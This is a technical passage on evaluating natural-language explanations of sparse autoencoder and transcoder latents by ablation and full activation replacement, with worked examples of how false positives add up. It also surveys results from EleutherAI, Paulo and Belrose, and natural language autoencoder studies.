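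Unlike a correlation, the ablation score also depends on the scale of the predictions. Suppose a unit fires on 0.1% of tokens with a strength of 1, and a simulator marks every active token and 1% of the inactive ones. If it predicts 1 on each marked token and sensitivity is uniform across tokens, the ablation score is about −9, because there are ten false alarms for every real activation. With the best linear rescaling, the score rises to 0.09, the square of the correlation of 0.30. Rarity therefore still affects the ablation score. The score also requires text in which the unit fires, since otherwise the numerator and denominator are both close to zero.

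### Rebuilding activations from token patterns

Ablation scoring changes one unit at a time, but *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tested explanations of a whole dictionary at once, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. It used Neuron to Graph to make token-pattern explanations, which predicted a value for every latent. The autoencoder's decoder turned these values back into activations, and the model continued from there. The paper measured how much this raised the model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the actual next token.

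Before decoding, the paper multiplies each prediction by

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[s\,a]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]},$$

where $s$ is the predicted value and $a$ the real one, with the averages estimated on a training set. This factor minimises the average squared error. For an on/off prediction, the rescaled value is the unit's average activation over all the tokens that the explanation marks, false alarms included. In the price example, "currency symbols" would lead to a prediction of 4.7 on each marked token and "prices" to one of about 1.2, because nine of the twelve tokens that "prices" covers have an activation of zero. An imprecise explanation therefore does less damage, but it also restores less of the real activation.

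The token patterns captured more of GPT-2 small than bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) did. The loss was lower for dictionaries with more latents and for those with fewer latents active at a time. Allowing fewer active latents normally worsens an autoencoder's own reconstruction, so the lower loss in the second case probably comes from latents that token patterns describe better.

The test also gives recall more weight for latents that fire often. The next table shows the number of errors over 100,000 tokens for an explanation with a recall of 0.5 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

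| Firing rate | Missed activations | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,000 | 90 |
| 1% | 500 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 5 | 100 |

If each error does similar damage, recall matters most for the densest latent, and false positives matter most for the two sparsest. An unweighted average of F1 scores would not reflect this.

### How false positives add up

An SAE rebuilds an activation vector as $\hat x = b + \sum_i a_i d_i$, where $a_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction and $b$ is a fixed offset. If predictions $s_i$ replace the real values, the total error is

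$$x - \hat x_s = (x - \hat x) + \sum_i (a_i - s_i)\,d_i.$$

The first term is the SAE's own error, which would remain even if every explanation were perfect. The second term sums the errors in the predicted activations of every latent in the dictionary, and nearly all of those latents should be zero.

Suppose a dictionary has 131,072 latents, of which 50 are active on a typical token. If every explanation has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simulator wrongly switches on about 131 latents per token. The table assumes a recall of 0.9, so the simulator also correctly switches on 45.

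| False-positive rate | Wrongly active latents | Share of predicted latents that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13,102 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,310 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 131 | 26% |
| 0.01% | 13 | 77% |

At 0.1%, each explanation scores very well by itself. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, and its correlation would be 0.94 on a sample where a tenth of the tokens are active. But together the explanations switch on almost three wrong latents for every right one.

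These errors badly distort the rebuilt vector. Suppose that all active latents have a strength of 1 and that their decoder directions are at right angles. Setting every latent to zero leaves a squared error of 50. Using the predictions leaves a larger error of 136, with 5 from the missed latents and 131 from the false ones. Rescaling the predictions by the factor above reduces the error to about 38, which means that the explanations recover less than a quarter of what the latents contribute. If the false latents tend to point in similar directions, their errors reinforce each other and the total error is larger.

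These are the same errors that give a rare latent low precision on ordinary text, but counted across latents for one token instead of across tokens for one latent. A reader could have spotted the problem from the correlation on ordinary text, which would be 0.48 for a latent with the average firing rate, but not from the score on enriched text.

This problem is much smaller for a layer of dense units. If 46% of the 512 neurons in Bricken and colleagues' model are active, as on their random examples, about 236 neurons should be on. A false-positive rate of 0.1% then wrongly switches on an average of 0.3 more, and even a rate of 10% adds only 28. Most of the difficulty for such a layer is in predicting how strongly each neuron is active.

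### Replacing the encoder with a language model

EleutherAI tried replacing a model's activations with predictions based on English explanations, using an SAE with about 131,000 latents on layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. Its researchers split the task into two parts, identifying which latents are active (the others stay at zero) and predicting how strongly each of those activates.

The researchers first measured how many active latents the model needs when those latents keep their real activation strengths. With only the strongest 20% of the active latents, the difference between the model's predictions and the original ones was within an order of magnitude of the difference with the full SAE. When the researchers chose latents at random, the model needed most of them. Strong activations matter most here, as they do in a correlation.

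Next, Llama 3.1 8B used each explanation to predict whether the latent was active on the last token of a 32-token passage. For each passage, it made predictions for all the active latents and 1,000 random inactive ones.

| Method | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations from the strongest examples | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Explanations from examples of all strengths | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| The same, judged by Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.27 |
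| The same, with the explanation's fuzzing score in the prompt | 0.58 | 0.28 |

The false-positive rate was around 10%, so across the whole dictionary of 131,000 latents, about 13,000 would be wrongly predicted to be active on every token. The F1 scores are low, but they still overstate performance because the sample contained only 1,000 inactive latents. With a recall of 0.42 and the same false-positive rate, F1 over the whole dictionary would be about 0.003.

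A stricter threshold did not solve this. Counting a latent as active only when Llama was more than 99.9% confident still left about 170 predicted latents, and a truly active latent was among them only 1% of the time. Wrongly predicted latents would do less harm if their decoder directions were close to those of the correct ones. EleutherAI tested this by pairing the predicted latents with the real ones as favourably as possible, and found no sign that their directions were close.

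Even on latents known to be active, predicted strengths correlated with the real ones at only 0.16 to 0.21. This measurement is similar to an active-token score, and the low correlation suggests the explanations contain little information about strength.

In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) went on to test the complete replacement in Pythia-160M. They trained a transcoder with 32,768 latents, 32 of them active per token, to stand in for the MLP in the sixth layer. Llama 3 8B then predicted how strongly each latent would activate from its explanation, using a probability-weighted average over whole numbers.

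The raw predictions were far too high, so Paulo and Belrose used quantile normalisation. For each latent, this replaces the highest prediction with the highest real activation, the second highest with the second highest, and so on, so that the predictions have the same distribution as the real activations. The real distribution came from 10 million tokens and the predicted one from only 10,000 passages. They then kept the 32 largest values on each token.

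Normalisation makes the simulator mark each latent as active about as often as it really is, which makes precision and recall equal. If half of the marked tokens are wrong, the simulator has also missed half of the real activations. Normalisation cannot correct the ranking of the predictions, and it needs plenty of data because a latent with the average firing rate is active in only about ten of 10,000 passages. With 1,000 passages, the results were much worse.

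Simulating every latent gave about the same loss as a Pythia model 10–15% of the way through training. Setting the MLP's output to zero also gave about the same loss, so the explanations for all 32,768 latents had contributed almost nothing measurable. Paulo and Belrose obtained similar results with an SAE on the residual stream. Without normalisation, they could not simulate even 20% of the latents without spoiling the model's performance.

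They attribute the failure mainly to false positives, latents wrongly predicted to be active. The explanations correctly gave inactive latents a value of zero only about 80% of the time, which produces roughly 6,500 false positives for 32 active latents. Even at 99%, there would be about ten false positives for every active latent. But explanations with higher detection scores had higher recall and fewer false positives, and replacing the best-scoring latents did less damage than replacing random ones. Detection scores can therefore rank explanations usefully even when none of them is precise enough for this task.

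One variant did beat setting the output to zero. It took the target distribution from the real activations on the test passages, information the simulator would not normally have. Paulo and Belrose expect that 100,000 passages would produce a similar gain without this information, but they did not test this because of the cost.

### Later work with trained reconstructors

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. These do not use a dictionary, so there are no longer 131,072 separate predictions whose errors can add up. One language model describes a whole activation vector in a few hundred words, and another rebuilds the vector from the description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The reconstructions account for 60–80% of the variance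 in the activations.

Results from putting edited text back into a model are mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the description to one about a mouse and pushed the model's activation in the corresponding direction. This worked about half the time. Replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on the earlier Claude Haiku 3.5.

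Accurate reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a correct description, because the second model learns to use whatever cues the first one writes. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the claims in these descriptions against the source text. In all four publicly released autoencoders, more than 75% of the claims were contradicted or unsupported. In three autoencoders they trained, such claims and writing defects became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of verifiably false claims, a narrower category, stayed roughly flat. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that with longer training, reconstruction kept improving but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's historical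 period or the method behind a mathematical answer.

EleutherAI fine-tuned one version of Llama 3.1 8B to predict active latents. Its other simulators had no training on the explanations they read, so success with them would have been better evidence that the explanations were right.

### Cost and the autoencoder's own errors

The number of predictions required limits the use of full replacement. Paulo and Belrose needed 327 million predictions to simulate one layer of a small model on one token in each of 10,000 passages. The same experiment with 131,072 latents would take 1.3 billion.

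The SAE or transcoder also limits how well the model can perform with predicted activations. In Pythia-160M, inserting the transcoder with its real activations already raised the loss to that of a model 25% of the way through training, and the residual-stream SAE raised it to the level at about 10%. This leaves so little performance to lose that a mediocre set of explanations is hard to distinguish from a useless one.

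The choice of baseline can hide this damage. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reports that its largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovers 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4 relative to setting the residual stream to zero. Zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that almost any substitute scores well by comparison. The same SAE raises GPT-4's loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) argues more generally that changes in loss can rank methods but do not measure faithfulness in absolute terms.

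A poor result could come from the latents, the explanations or the simulator. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed people four passages that activate a latent and one that does not. People picked out the odd one 64% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Many latents may therefore have a recognisable pattern that a one-sentence explanation does not capture precisely.

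A good ablation score also wouldn't necessarily show how the model uses a neuron. Bills and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. It might lead later layers to predict a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. In either case, the explanation "full stops" would predict its activations perfectly and get a perfect ablation score.
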